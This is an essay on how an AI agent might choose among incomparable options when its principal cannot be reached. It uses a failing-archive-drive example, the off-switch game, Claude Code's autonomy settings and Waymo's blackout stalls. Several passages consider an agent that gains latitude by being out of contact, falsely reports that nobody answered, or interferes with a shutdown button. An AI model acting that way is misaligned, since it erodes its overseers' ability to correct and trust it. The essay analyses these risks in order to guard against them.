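# What an AI agent should do when its options are incomparable and no one can be asked

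## Incomparable options and the advice to ask a person

An AI agent is a program that chooses and carries out actions on someone's behalf, often for hours without a person approving each step. Its *principal* is the person or organization whose instructions it follows. Principals usually want several things at once. An investor wants high returns and little risk, and a hospital wants good care and low costs, so an agent serving either has to trade one aim against the other. This is usually easy because one option is plainly better. Sometimes, however, no option is better than the rest, but they are not equally good either. The principal's aims then do not determine which one the agent should take.

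The usual advice for such cases is *deferral*, in which the agent asks the principal to choose and waits for an answer. If the principal is asleep, has no signal or takes too long to reply, the agent needs a *fallback rule*, which selects one of the options it has not ruled out without deciding which is better.

### When neither option is better

Two options are *incomparable* when neither is better than the other and they are not equally good. Philosophers disagree about the term. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* calls such options "incommensurable" and reserves "incomparable" for pairs that stand in no positive relation of value. The first, wider definition suits an agent better because it covers every pair of options that cannot be ranked as better, worse or equal.

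The standard argument that such pairs exist is the small-improvement test. *Hard Choices*, an essay by the philosopher Ruth Chang, applies it to dessert. A diner tastes lemon sorbet and apple pie and judges that neither tastes better. To find out whether they tie, the diner adds whipped cream to the pie, which definitely improves it. If the plain pie and the sorbet had tied, the improved pie would taste better than the sorbet. But the diner still finds neither better, so the original two were not tied. Chang deliberately picks a trivial example. The diner is the authority on how the desserts taste to them right now, so it is hard to attribute the verdict to missing information.

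Any improvement to one of two tied options, however small, settles the choice, but a small improvement to one of two incomparable options leaves it unsettled. Incomparability also differs from ignorance of what the principal wants. An ignorant agent could ask the principal, who has a definite ranking of the options. When the options are incomparable, even a principal who knew everything relevant would not have one.

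Not everyone accepts the test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that some philosophers think the options do have an exact ranking, but people know too little to see it. Others, most influentially John Broome, think that "better than" is vague in the way that "bald" is vague, so that one of the ordinary relations holds but it is indeterminate which. This dispute probably matters less to an agent than to a philosopher. Whoever is right, an agent with an hour to act has several defensible ways of weighing its principal's aims that rank the options differently, and it may be unable to narrow them down in time.

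Hájek and Rabinowicz (2022), in *Degrees of commensurability and the repugnant conclusion*, offer a way to make this exact by modelling a comparison of value with a class of permissible preference orderings, rather than the single correct ordering that the older approach assumes. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, applies the idea to machines with several objectives. Wang argues that ethics experts could agree completely on which values count and also agree that no precise exchange rate between, say, efficiency and fairness is the correct one. Each reasonable exchange rate is a *permitted weighting*. One option is better than another if it scores higher under every permitted weighting, and two options are equally good if they score the same under every one. They are incomparable if some permitted weightings favour the first and others favour the second.

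Wang also sketches how a machine could detect the third case. It would use a set of reward models (functions that score outcomes) that differ only in their weights, and count one option as better only if every model scored it higher. Wang has not tested whether this is feasible and expects it to be slower and use more resources than a single model.

Even when some options are incomparable, an agent should still rule out the dominated ones, and it can usually do so without asking anyone. An option is *undominated* if no other available option beats it under every permitted weighting.

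### A failing drive at night

Suppose an agent is looking after an archive's digital storage overnight when a drive begins to fail. The drive holds the only copies of two collections, one of oral recordings and one of survey records. It will last long enough for the agent to copy one collection properly or both badly. The agent cannot reach its principal, the archive's curator, before morning.

The curator cares about cultural worth, which has weight *w*, and research use, which has weight 1 − *w*. The curator regards any *w* from 0.3 to 0.7 as reasonable and no value in that range as the right one. Copying the recordings scores 10 for cultural worth and 2 for research use, for a total of 10*w* + 2(1 − *w*) = 2 + 8*w*. The survey records score 3 for cultural worth and 9 for research use, for a total of 3*w* + 9(1 − *w*) = 9 − 6*w*.

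| Option | Cultural worth, research use | Total | *w* = 0.3 | *w* = 0.5 | *w* = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: copy the oral recordings | (10, 2) | 2 + 8*w* | 4.4 | 6 | 7.6 |
| B: copy the survey records | (3, 9) | 9 − 6*w* | 7.2 | 6 | 4.8 |
| D: make poor copies of both | (5, 5) | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| N: do nothing | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

As *w* rises from 0.3 to 0.7, A's score rises from 4.4 to 7.6 and B's falls from 7.2 to 4.8. The scores are equal at 0.5. The survey records (B) score higher below that point and the recordings (A) score higher above it, and the curator's aims allow weightings on both sides. A and B are not tied, because 0.5 is only one of many permitted weightings.

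The small-improvement test leads to the same conclusion. Suppose the agent finds a setting that preserves the recordings with slightly better sound, and call this option A+, with scores of (11, 2) and a total of 2 + 9*w*. A+ beats A under every permitted weighting, but B still beats A+ whenever *w* is below about 0.47, compared with 0.5 for A. To settle the choice, an improvement would have to raise the cultural worth of the recordings from 10 to more than 19.3, so that they beat the survey records even at *w* = 0.3.

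D beats A when *w* is below 0.375 and beats B when *w* is above two thirds, so neither dominates it and it stays on the list. Yet no permitted weighting puts D first, because D always scores 5 and the better of A and B always scores at least 6.

N scores 0 at every weight, below each of the other three options, so the agent can rule it out before applying any fallback rule. Doing nothing would lose both of the archive's collections, though it is easily mistaken for caution.

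This example makes two simplifications. A real curator's tolerance would not end at exactly 0.3, and a weighted sum assumes that one more point of research use is worth the same however many points an option already has. Neither simplification creates the problem, because A and B would still change places somewhere in the middle of the range if its ends were vague or the lines were slightly curved.

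### Chang's proposal

In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang wants machines to stop and ask in choices like the one between A and B. She proposes designing machines that recognise hard choices, by which she means choices between options that are "on a par", meaning that people can compare them, but neither is better and they are not equally good. She argues that present designs have no room for such choices. Chang treats parity as distinct from incomparability in the Encyclopedia's narrow sense, but the wide sense includes both.

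A project she leads at Oxford is trying to build the alternative with simplified "toy" models. *The Parity Model*, from Oxford's Faculty of Law, gives recruitment as an example. The system ranks candidates by its designers' criteria and flags hard choices for the hiring committee. The committee works out which values matter most in the situation, and its answer affects both the outcome and how the algorithm treats later candidates.

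If A and B really are incomparable, the curator has no hidden ranking, so asking cannot gather information. Chang's reason for asking a person rather than using a cleverer algorithm is that people can commit to an option in a hard choice. Cheng's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium* summarises a February 2025 talk in which Chang distinguished committing from drifting. Someone who commits to an option puts themselves behind it and so makes it more valuable than it was before, while someone who drifts takes the option without standing behind it. Either way, what people do in hard choices determines what they value from then on. A machine might predict how a person would commit, but she argues that if the person never actually does so, the machine's values and the person's diverge.

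Chang put the point less technically in an interview for *Ruth Chang*, a profile in the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell. Well-meaning parents may pick a child's career, city and spouse without making a bad choice, but the child still ends up as the version of themselves that their parents chose.

The claim that commitment creates value is the most contestable part of this argument. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Broome accepts that deciding can sometimes create value but doubts that it always does. The case for deferral does not seem to need so strong a claim. The curator is in charge of the archive and will have to answer for what survives, which is reason enough to let the curator choose among defensible trade-offs.

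Prediction also has a more practical problem. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) model a person who has to pick between options that are incomparable to them. The person combines their aims with a weight that varies from one occasion to the next, and so picks one option today and the other next month. If the curator's weight *w* has varied around 0.5 over the years, the archive's records will show the curator saving recordings on some occasions and survey data on others. An agent that assumed a single fixed preference behind those records would mistake a reasonable curator for an erratic one and learn very little about what to do tonight.

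The same paper models deferral as a game in which a machine can act at once, do nothing, or defer to a human, who then decides. Benavoli and colleagues prove that when the human may have incomparable options, deferring to a rational human is never dominated by either of the other moves. This is a respectable argument for asking, but it assumes that the human replies. Where no move dominates the others, the machine in their account remains undecided and takes no action. That is harmless in many settings, but at the archive, taking no action is N, the only option that every permitted weighting rules out.

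So an agent that scrupulously does nothing until someone answers can end up with the worst result available. Designers can't always fix this by keeping a person on call. As Wang points out, a self-driving car that handed every hard choice to its driver would be pointless and dangerous.

Chang's framework seems to leave room for something else. She holds that flipping a coin in a hard choice is never "intrinsically" permissible, meaning permissible because of how the options relate to one another. She separates this from "extrinsic" grounds for choosing, such as saving time. The fact that a drive will fail within an hour seems to be an extrinsic ground for choosing quickly. But it isn't a reason to choose the recordings over the survey records, so the agent still needs a rule for that part of the decision.

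### What a fallback rule should achieve

A fallback rule cannot find the right answer between A and B, because we are assuming there isn't one. Some rules can still be better than others, and we can judge them by five criteria.

1. The rule should never select a dominated option. This is close to a standard that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to the economist Amartya Sen, on which a choice is justified as long as the chosen option is not worse than any alternative. A, B and D pass and N fails. The check has to come first, or a rule such as "when in doubt, do nothing" would let both collections go.

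2. It should work within the time available. An agent that is still comparing options when the drive dies has in effect selected N. How much time there is depends on the case, so a rule that suits a night at the archive may be useless to a car.

3. Repeated use should not lead to a worse result. The Encyclopedia illustrates the danger with someone who moves from a musical career to a legal one and then to a slightly worse musical career, where each step is permissible because the two careers are incomparable. The archive has its own version. The agent plans A+, switches to B, and then switches to A. It may make the first switch because A+ and B are incomparable, and the second because B and A are. It ends with A, which is worse than A+ under every permitted weighting, and it has wasted some of the drive's last hour on switching. A rule that looks only at the options of the moment cannot catch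 this.

4. It should leave the principal's authority intact. The agent may have to save one collection and lose the other, and no rule can undo that in the morning. But saving the recordings tonight does not mean that the curator has decided in favour of cultural worth, and the agent should not adjust its weights for later cases as if that had happened. Nor should the rule reward the agent for being out of contact. If an agent gets more latitude whenever nobody answers, it has a reason to ask late, or to ask in a way that is easy to miss.

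5. It should be open to audit. The curator should be able to see in the morning which options the agent considered, which it excluded as dominated, what range of weights it used and which rule made the selection. A useful entry would record that A led above 0.5 and B below it, because this tells the curator that the agent acted on a fallback rule and had not found one collection to be more valuable. The entry also has to be short. Every minute the agent spends on explaining itself is a minute of copying lost.

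## When a principal counts as unavailable

A fallback rule lets an agent make a choice that belongs to someone else, so the condition for using one should be narrow. A principal is unavailable for a particular choice if the agent cannot get an answer, from the principal or someone the principal has authorised, in time to act on it and without unacceptable expense or disruption. Availability therefore depends on the choice and its deadline, not just on where the person is. A sleeping curator can be unavailable to decide which collection to copy tonight but available to decide which drive to buy next week.

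### Four obstacles to an answer

The curator may be *unreachable*, with the phone off or the network down. Asking again on a channel that is down achieves nothing, so the agent should try any other channel it has, then a deputy. If no one answers, it should use its fallback rule.

A principal who is *too slow* will answer, but too late for the answer to matter. If the curator won't read messages until 08:00, the agent should still send the question, because it may have misjudged the reply time and because the curator will want to know what happened. The agent should not delay the work to wait for a reply.

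Sometimes the agent can reach the principal only by disturbing them. Calling the curator at home at two in the morning would probably work, so the curator is strictly speaking available, and the agent has to weigh the disturbance against what the answer could change. Suppose the agent would otherwise copy the oral recordings (A). The curator's answer could improve on that by at most 2.8 points, which is the lead that the survey records (B) have at *w* = 0.3. The maximum is also 2.8 points if the agent would otherwise copy B. The call is therefore clearly unjustified only if the disturbance counts for more than 2.8 points, and few curators would rate a broken night that highly against an irreplaceable collection. If it counts for less, the decision depends on the disputed weight, and it would help if the curator had said in advance what is worth a phone call.

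Developers can easily set the penalty for contacting a principal too high. Benavoli and colleagues add a small penalty for messages to their model of deferral and find that a machine certain of the human's aims then never asks, even if the human never makes a mistake. They advise people who value their role as supervisors not to penalise messages. A developer who trains an agent to minimise interruptions imposes such a penalty, perhaps without meaning to.

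Finally, the principal may answer promptly but be *unfit to decide*. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. In their view, a car that offered such a young child a prominent button for shutting it down would be acting irresponsibly. They add that the argument would not apply to an adult with a physical disability, since the problem is the toddler's limited reasoning. When the principal is unfit, the agent should find someone else with authority, such as a parent. An agent could abuse this obstacle more easily than the others, because it might conclude that anyone who disagreed with it was not thinking clearly. It should therefore base any finding of unfitness on evidence other than the answer itself.

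### The timing test

A question can affect a choice only if the reply arrives before the agent has to start acting. If the work takes *a* minutes and must be finished by time *T*, the reply must arrive by *T* − *a*. The reply to a question sent at time *t*, with a delay of *r*, arrives in time if *t* + *r* ≤ *T* − *a*.

At the archive, the drive fails at 02:40 and copying takes 30 minutes, so the cut-off is 02:10. If the agent notices the fault at 02:00, it can wait at most ten minutes. The curator will answer at 08:00, nearly six hours too late, so waiting for that answer results in N, the loss of both collections.

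The agent needs to know the chance of a reply before the cut-off, because the average reply time can mislead. If the curator has an even chance of hearing the phone and replying within five minutes, and otherwise replies at 08:00, the average delay is about three hours. That fails the test badly, yet half the time the answer would come soon enough to use.

The deadline is an estimate too. If the drive might fail at any time from 02:30 onwards, the safe cut-off is 02:00 and the agent has no time to wait.

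One alternative to waiting or giving up is to ask a deputy, who might be on call and answer in five minutes. But the deputy needs authority over this kind of choice. A technician may have permission to replace drives but no say in which collection matters more. The curator should also set the order in which the agent contacts deputies, because otherwise the agent could influence the answer by choosing whom to ask.

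The other middle course is to send the question and begin the fallback while waiting. At 02:00 the agent messages the curator and starts copying the recordings. If the curator replies by 02:10 and asks for the survey records, the agent drops the first copy, starts the second and finishes at 02:40. If no reply comes, it finishes the recordings at 02:30, with ten minutes to spare. This is better than sitting idle until 02:10, as long as the abandoned copy does not wear out the drive or fill the backup disk. By 02:09 the agent has copied almost a third of the recordings and may be tempted to resist the curator's answer for that reason. It should not, because a third of a discarded copy is worth nothing under the scores in the example.

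### The off-switch game

The early formal case for deferring comes from the off-switch game, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues devised to study when a machine would let a person switch it off. A robot has a plan, which it can carry out without consulting anyone. It can also switch itself off, or tell the human about the plan and wait. If it waits, the human either lets the plan go ahead or switches the robot off. The robot is trying to do what is best for the human but is unsure how much the plan is worth to them.

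Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60% chance that the plan is worth 10 to the human and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Going ahead is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. Asking is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average, because a rational human permits the plan if it is good and stops it if it is bad. The general theorem is that asking a rational human is never worse than the other two moves, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the plan could turn out either way.

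Human error weakens the result. If the human gives the wrong answer with probability *e*, asking is worth 6 − 10*e*, which beats going ahead only while *e* is below 0.4. A robot that is certain the plan is worth 10 has nothing to learn from asking, so any chance of error makes asking worse than going ahead. The same reasoning applies to the toddler case, and it is why the researchers behind the theorem want machines to stay uncertain about what people value.

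The game assumes that the human always responds and that waiting has no downside. Suppose a reply comes only with probability *q*. If the plan never goes ahead without a reply, asking is worth 6*q*, while acting alone is worth 2, so the robot does better not to ask whenever *q* is below one third. If the robot may instead go ahead after a time limit, asking is worth 6*q* + 2(1 − *q*), or 2 + 4*q*, which is never less than 2. A fallback rule can therefore support deferral, because an agent that knows it can act if nobody answers loses nothing by asking, provided that waiting until the limit has no downside.

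### Adding incomparable options

In the off-switch game, the plan has a definite value to the human, either positive or negative. Replacing B with A at the archive has no definite value, because the change is worth 14*w* − 7, which ranges from −2.8 to 2.8 across the permitted values of *w*.

The game in which Benavoli and colleagues let a machine act, do nothing or defer is an extension of the off-switch game to such cases. The human has a separate utility for each aim, the choice is between a new option and the status quo, and the machine compares its moves only by dominance. Their result about deferring to a rational human is part of Proposition 5, which also covers humans who make mistakes:

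| | Machine knows the human's utilities | Machine is uncertain about them |
|---|---|---|
| Human chooses without error | Never dominated | Never dominated |
| Human sometimes errs | Always dominated | Depends on the case |

The bottom-left cell matters most here, because a reasonable curator whose weighting shifts over the years can seem to belong in that row. Benavoli and colleagues prove that a machine that mistakes such shifts for error, and has no uncertainty of its own, will never find it best to defer. In 1,000 simulated cases based on noisy preferences, a machine using a single best estimate of the human's utility never deferred. Such an agent could wrongly judge its principal unfit to decide when the principal was only facing a hard choice. Benavoli and colleagues would prevent this by letting people report that two options are incomparable, instead of forcing them to pick.

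The proposition covers only cases in which one move dominates another. The machine's inaction in all other cases looks like an assumption. Suppose the agent is already copying the survey records, which is option B, and is considering a switch to A. Acting yields A's scores of (10, 2), and doing nothing yields B's scores of (3, 9). Deferring also yields (3, 9), because Benavoli and colleagues assume that the human keeps the status quo unless the new option is better. No move dominates another, so the proposition gives no reason to choose any of the three, including doing nothing.

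Keeping the status quo is easy to defend in some settings. In the paper's running example, a customer service worker has already decided to refund a customer and the machine suggests something else, so keeping the status quo respects a person's decision. In the archive case, nobody decided that the drive should fail. If the status quo there is N, with scores of (0, 0), the same model favours action, because A beats N on both aims and a rational curator would approve it. The agent loses both collections only if its designers treat being undecided between A and B as a reason to do nothing. Proposition 5 does not settle whether inaction is a good rule in general.

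Benavoli and colleagues consider a missing operator once, when they discuss shutdown. An aircraft's autopilot can hand over to a qualified pilot, but where there is no such person, they rely on surrounding infrastructure to bring the system into a fail-safe state. The game itself includes nothing like this.

### Who decides that nobody is there

Someone has to tell the agent whether its principal is present, or the agent has to work it out. Claude Code, a programming agent made by Anthropic, has had trouble with both.

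In *Proceed Without Asking* (July 2026), Elliot Milco published a paragraph from Claude Code's system prompt, the background text the model receives along with a user's requests. The paragraph says that the agent is operating autonomously and that the user "is not watching in real time and cannot answer questions mid-task". It tells the agent to go ahead without asking if an action is reversible and follows from the original request, and to stop only for destructive actions or for changes of scope that the user must decide.

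Milco, who uses the tool, objects that the premise was false because the user was there and could answer. The paragraph was active on Milco's personal machine even though that machine was set to manual mode, in which Claude Code asks before most actions. Milco found the text in two places in the program file and concluded that Claude Code inserts it only under certain settings, but could not tell which. This is one user's report, and it does not establish that the paragraph caused the unwanted work that prompted Milco's search. The text's existence is easier to confirm, since Milco gives the search command that finds it.

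Milco responded with a counter-instruction to assume that the user is always watching and to refer any technical decision with "more than one defensible resolution" to them. That phrase describes incomparable options rather well. But the assumption that the user is watching becomes false as soon as Milco leaves the desk. Both texts present availability as permanent, when it can change several times in an afternoon.

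According to Anthropic's documentation on permission modes, Claude Code can do more or less in a user's absence, depending on the mode. In auto mode, now the built-in default for interactive terminal sessions, a second model reviews actions in the user's place, and Claude is "nudged" to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions. A stricter mode called dontAsk, intended for automated runs, denies every action that would normally require the user's approval, unless the user has approved it in advance. It also blocks the agent's tool for asking questions, and the session never waits for input.

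The stricter mode meets the requirement that an agent should not gain latitude by being out of contact, but it doesn't solve the archive's problem. If the curator had not approved any copying beforehand, the agent would be left with N, and if the curator had approved both copies, the agent would still have to choose. Anthropic distinguishes requests for permission, such as permission to delete files, from clarifying questions, such as which database to use. The choice between A and B is a clarifying question. A reviewing model can confirm that each copy is safe and within the agent's remit, but because both are, its approval doesn't settle which one to make.

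For a time in 2026, Anthropic's Claude Code also used a timer, continuing by itself if a user left a question unanswered. TimOnWeb's *Make Claude Code wait for your answer again* complains that the window was only 60 seconds. When the time ran out, the tool adopted whichever option was selected in the dialog, according to Classmethod's *I investigated the automatic continuation setting (askUserQuestionTimeout)*. This is a sort of fallback rule, but it would be hard to defend as a way of choosing between two collections.

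The timer answered a real complaint. An engineer on the Claude Code team who posts as Thariq explained on Hacker News that questions had begun to block long jobs. Another user recalled leaving a project to run for hours and returning to find that the agent had stopped early on to ask a question. Thariq apologised for how the team had introduced the change and said it should have been optional. According to an Anthropic release note, question dialogs no longer continue by default, but users can turn the timer on.

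An agent can assume too readily that its principal is absent and take a decision away from someone who was still thinking about it, or it can wait hours for an answer when no one is there. Shortening the timer makes the first error more common, and lengthening it makes the second waste more time. Better evidence of whether anyone is there would reduce both errors. In *askTool timeout causes incorrect behavior*, a thread on the forum of the coding agent Cursor, a user reports testing its question tool with a partly typed answer in the box, and again with an option selected but not yet confirmed. The question timed out in both tests, even though the typing and the selection were signs that someone was there.

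An agent should have to try to contact its principal before it may treat the principal as absent. It should use a channel that the principal normally answers, and it should ask as soon as it sees the choice coming. The message should state the deadline. A curator who reads "reply by 02:10 or I will copy one collection without you" can tell that the decision can't wait until morning.

The agent should also log the attempt in a form the curator can check. A useful entry for the archive would record that the agent noticed the fault at 02:00, rang the curator at 02:01 and the deputy at 02:03, got no answer from either, and worked to a cut-off of 02:10. The curator should look most closely at the gap between noticing and asking, because an agent that noticed at 02:00 but rang at 02:09 left the curator only one minute to wake up and decide. A log written by the agent alone is weak evidence, so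 the times should come from the phone system or the message server where possible. Even these records can't guarantee that the agent made an honest effort on a given night, but over a year a curator could see whether it reports "no answer" more often than the people it tried to reach would expect.

### When every agent asks at once

How long a principal takes to reply also depends on how many other agents are asking, which the timing test has so far left out. An example comes from San Francisco, where a substation fire on 20 December 2025 cut power to roughly 30% of the city and many traffic lights went dark.

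Waymo runs a driverless taxi service there. Its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to cross. The staff give advice and do not take control of the car (Axios, *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies*, 2025). Waymo (2026) told California's utilities regulator in a filing that its cars wait for an answer, which usually comes promptly.

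The blackout began to affect signals at about noon, and the cars had no notable difficulty for several hours. At about 17:00, requests rose well above their usual level and replies slowed. Some cars stood at dark intersections waiting for confirmation, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service at about 17:55. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and attributes the delays to a "concentrated spike" in requests.

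According to the county's transportation authority, SFCTA, at least three Waymo cars obstructed emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. SFCTA also says more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled, which seems to be a misreading. Waymo's filing lists 829 cars operating in the affected area between noon and 23:00, and 1,593 *stops* of two minutes or more. Some of those stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic, and in over 96% of them the car eventually drove on by itself.

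The cars faced a question of fact, whether it was safe to cross a junction, and the staff could often see the answer. Their options were not incomparable, but the case is evidence of what happens to reply times when one event prompts many agents to defer to humans. Even a modest excess of requests can cause long waits. If staff can answer 20 requests a minute and the cars send 30, the queue grows by ten a minute. After 15 minutes, a new request has 150 ahead of it and waits seven and a half minutes. (These figures are illustrative. SFCTA reports that Waymo declined to disclose its ratio of remote staff to cars.) A car that estimated its wait from an ordinary Saturday would be badly wrong, and waiting did harm because cars stopped at junctions were obstacles.

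Agents that recognize some options as incomparable may make such surges more likely. Benavoli and colleagues expect a machine that learns several utilities to be more uncertain than one that learns a single utility, and so to defer more often. Deferring more often may be right for one machine with one attentive human, but it puts a heavier load on a small staff that serves hundreds of machines.

Waymo set its confirmation rules early on, when it ran fewer cars, and described them as effective during smaller outages. It has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark traffic signals, and a way to mark a whole region as blacked out so that cars there send fewer requests. The second change lets one human judgement replace separate requests from hundreds of cars, but only in a situation that someone foresaw. Philip Koopman, an engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University,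 argues in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that after a mishandled blackout, regulators should demand proof that the company can handle an earthquake.

The archive could face the same difficulty. If a power surge damaged drives at thirty institutions that share one on-call deputy, the deputy's usual five-minute reply time would be a poor guide to how long each agent would wait, so each agent would need to know the length of the queue. An agent with thirty questions ahead of it, at two minutes each, would wait an hour for an answer it needs in ten minutes, so it should leave its question in the queue and start copying.

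## Keeping the status quo

An agent that stops waiting for an answer can fall back on the *status quo rule*, keeping its present option unless another is better under every permitted weighting. Economists developed most of the theory behind the rule, partly to explain why people hold on to what they have.

### From inertia to a rule for agents

The agent leaves its current option *s* for another option *x* only if *x* scores higher than *s* under every permitted weighting, and no other available option scores higher than *x* under every permitted weighting. If no option meets both conditions, the agent keeps *s*. *Asymmetric Dominance, Deferral and Status Quo Bias* (Gerasimou, 2015) gives a formal version of this rule that uses a single incomplete preference ordering instead of a set of weightings.

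An agent that is copying the oral recordings (A) would therefore not switch to the survey records (B), but it would switch to the improved copy of the recordings (A+).

The idea goes back to the economist Truman Bewley, who wrote in 1986 about uncertainty rather than conflicting aims. Bewley's decision-maker can't settle on one probability for, say, a recession, and so considers a range. One investment is then better than another only if its expected payoff is higher under every probability in the range, so many pairs of investments can't be ranked. *Monetary Policy-Making in the Presence of Knightian Uncertainty* (2000), a discussion paper from the Reserve Bank of Australia, explains that such a person could make a series of inconsistent decisions. To prevent this, Bewley added the *inertia assumption*, which says that the decision-maker keeps the status quo unless an alternative is better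 under every probability considered.

The same arithmetic applies to the archive. If *w* were the probability of a recession, A would be an investment that pays 10 in a recession and 2 otherwise. The Reserve Bank paper also points out that a narrower range makes an agent more willing to switch. If the curator ruled out every *w* below 0.55, A would beat B at all the remaining weights, and an agent that was copying B would switch to A.

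According to a short review of *Knightian decision theory. I* (2002), the published version of Bewley's paper, its central problem is to make the inertia assumption precise and defend its rationality. The review counts three different definitions of inertia.

The economist Michael Mandler applied the idea, which came from the theory of uncertainty, to ordinary choices between goods. Behavioural economists usually explain people's attachment to their possessions by supposing that preferences change with ownership. In *Status quo maintenance reconsidered*, Mandler (2004) objects that this treats one person as a different agent for every set of possessions, so nobody can say whether a decision left the person better or worse off. Fixed but incomplete preferences explain the same behaviour without this problem. Mandler developed the point about sequences of choices in *Incomplete preferences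 and rational intransitivity of choice* (2005). In *The Rationality of Choice*, Mandler (2025) argues more generally that agents with gaps in their preferences can still protect themselves from harm by keeping the status quo until something unambiguously better comes along.

If the agent has not started copying anything, though, its present course is N, the loss of both collections. The rule then requires it to leave N but does not determine whether it should choose A, B or D (the poor copies of both). The Reserve Bank paper identifies the same gap in Bewley's theory. *Status Quo Bias, Multiple Priors and Uncertainty Aversion* (Ortoleva, 2008) fills the gap by adding a step that combines each option's scores across the whole range into a single ranking. An agent could do the same, but it would then be using a different rule for the hardest part of the decision.

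### Four things called the status quo

The term "status quo" has several meanings. Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988), in *Status quo bias in decision making*, the paper that made the bias famous, define the status quo as doing nothing or keeping to one's current or previous decision. Mandler's *Economics without Preferences*, which contains the 2025 chapter, adds "a customary decision". In everyday speech, the term means the way things are now.

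These differ in the archive case. Suppose the agent began at 02:00 to copy the recordings together with their index, which lists who is speaking on each one. From now on, A+ will mean this option instead of the copy with better sound, with the same scores of (11, 2). Suppose also that the archive's nightly routine is to make quick copies of everything.

| Meaning | At the archive | Option and scores |
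|---|---|---|
| The present state | Both collections are readable and neither has a copy | Unavailable once the drive fails |
| Doing nothing | The agent leaves the drive alone | N (0, 0) |
| Continuing the current plan | The agent goes on copying the recordings and index | A+ (11, 2) |
| Customary practice | The agent makes quick copies of both collections | D (5, 5) |

An agent told to "keep the status quo" could justify any of the last three options, and one of them loses everything. So the safety of defaulting to inaction, as OpenAI instructs its models to do in certain conflicts between rules, depends on what happens if the agent does nothing. A car that can pull over has a safer default than an agent looking after an archive on a failing drive.

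Gerasimou's model distinguishes two of these cases with an example about insurance. Someone who holds policy A and refuses to exchange it for B or C is still insured, while someone with no insurance who refuses all three is left without a policy. The two refusals look alike, but a fallback rule designed for the insured person can harm the uninsured one.

A situation can have more than one status quo. Nebel (2015), in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, gives the example of a Coca-Cola drinker who may care more about keeping the brand than keeping the taste. A curator could likewise care about keeping the archive's order of priorities or its total holdings, and the same copy might preserve one but upset the other.

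For an agent, the most defensible reading of "status quo" is whatever will happen if it refuses every change from now on. This is a forecast, normally the current plan if there is one and N if there isn't. Bossert and Suzumura (2007) describe a similar idea for repeated choices, in which the reference point at each stage is the option selected at the previous stage, provided it is still feasible. That condition matters at the archive. If a fault at 02:15 meant that the copy of the recordings could no longer finish, continuing it would be worth no more than N, and the agent should stop treating it as a safe default.

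### The argument from A+ to B to A

The main argument for the rule is that it prevents the slide from A+ to B to A, which leaves an agent with something worse than it had. Its premises are these:

1. A+ and B are incomparable, and so are B and A, although A+ is better than A.
2. The principal's aims do not forbid a swap between incomparable options.
3. The agent judges each swap separately, comparing only what it has with what it could have next.
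4. It is a failure to end with an option that is worse, under every permitted weighting, than one the agent could have kept.

Under these premises, the slide is possible and counts as a failure. The remedy depends on one more premise, which is arithmetical. If *x* beats *y* under every weighting and *y* beats *z* under every weighting, then *x* beats *z* under every weighting. An agent that swaps only for options that beat its current one under every weighting will therefore end up with its original option or a better one, however many swaps it is offered.

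Without the status quo rule, the agent could lose the index overnight. The recordings and index together take 36 minutes to copy, and either collection alone takes 30. At 02:05 the agent reconsiders, finds that the survey records (B) are no worse, discards its partial copy and starts copying them instead. The drive will fail in 35 minutes, so there is already too little time to save both the recordings and their index. At 02:10 the agent reconsiders again and returns to the recordings. It finishes copying them at 02:40 but has no time for the index, a loss of between 0.3 and 0.7 points, depending on *w*. Under the status quo rule, it would have refused the switch at 02:05.

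An agent that swaps freely might also be lucky. If it tossed a coin at each opportunity, it would keep A+ half the time, stop at B a quarter of the time and end with A a quarter of the time. *Money-Pump Arguments*, a book by the philosopher Johan Gustafsson, calls set-ups like this "non-forcing", since no step is compulsory. They would be a poor way for a swindler to make money, but an agent can lose an index this way even when no one is trying to exploit it.

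Gustafsson also argues that the first of the two swaps is the mistake. By the time the agent chooses between B and A, A+ is gone and neither remaining option is better than the other, so taking A is not irrational. The agent has cause to regret the first swap, where it turned down A+, which is better than the A it finally got. Gustafsson concludes that the first swap is irrational even if the agent later stops at B, because whether a choice is rational shouldn't depend on what the agent actually does afterwards. This supports the status quo rule, which blocks that swap.

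Gustafsson argues that rational preferences have no gaps, and would presumably prefer the agent to rank A and B. The agent can't do that, because the gap is in the curator's aims and the curator is asleep. Handfield, in *Rational choice and the transitivity of betterness*, is closer to Mandler, and treats keeping the status quo as a reasonable heuristic for agents who regard some options as incommensurate.

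Premise 3 is the most open to challenge, because an agent that considers what it has already done that night, or plans ahead to the end of it, might avoid the loss and still be free to change course.

### Remembering what was turned down

The rival rule lets the agent swap between incomparable options but forbids it to take anything worse than an option it has already turned down. The agent may still swap A+ for B at 02:05. If it does, it must refuse A at 02:10 because it remembers turning down A+. It therefore ends with either A+ or B.

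Sami Petersen worked out a more careful version in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023), as part of a dispute about AI shutdown. Elliott Thornley had proposed building AI systems whose preferences have gaps between being shut down at one time and at another, so that they would have no reason to interfere with the shutdown button. John Wentworth and David Lorell replied that agents with such gaps would follow dominated strategies, which are worse than an alternative in some respect and better in none. Their reply resembles the "coherence arguments", which hold that an agent must maximize expected utility or risk choosing dominated strategies. Thornley disputes those arguments in *There are no coherence theorems*.

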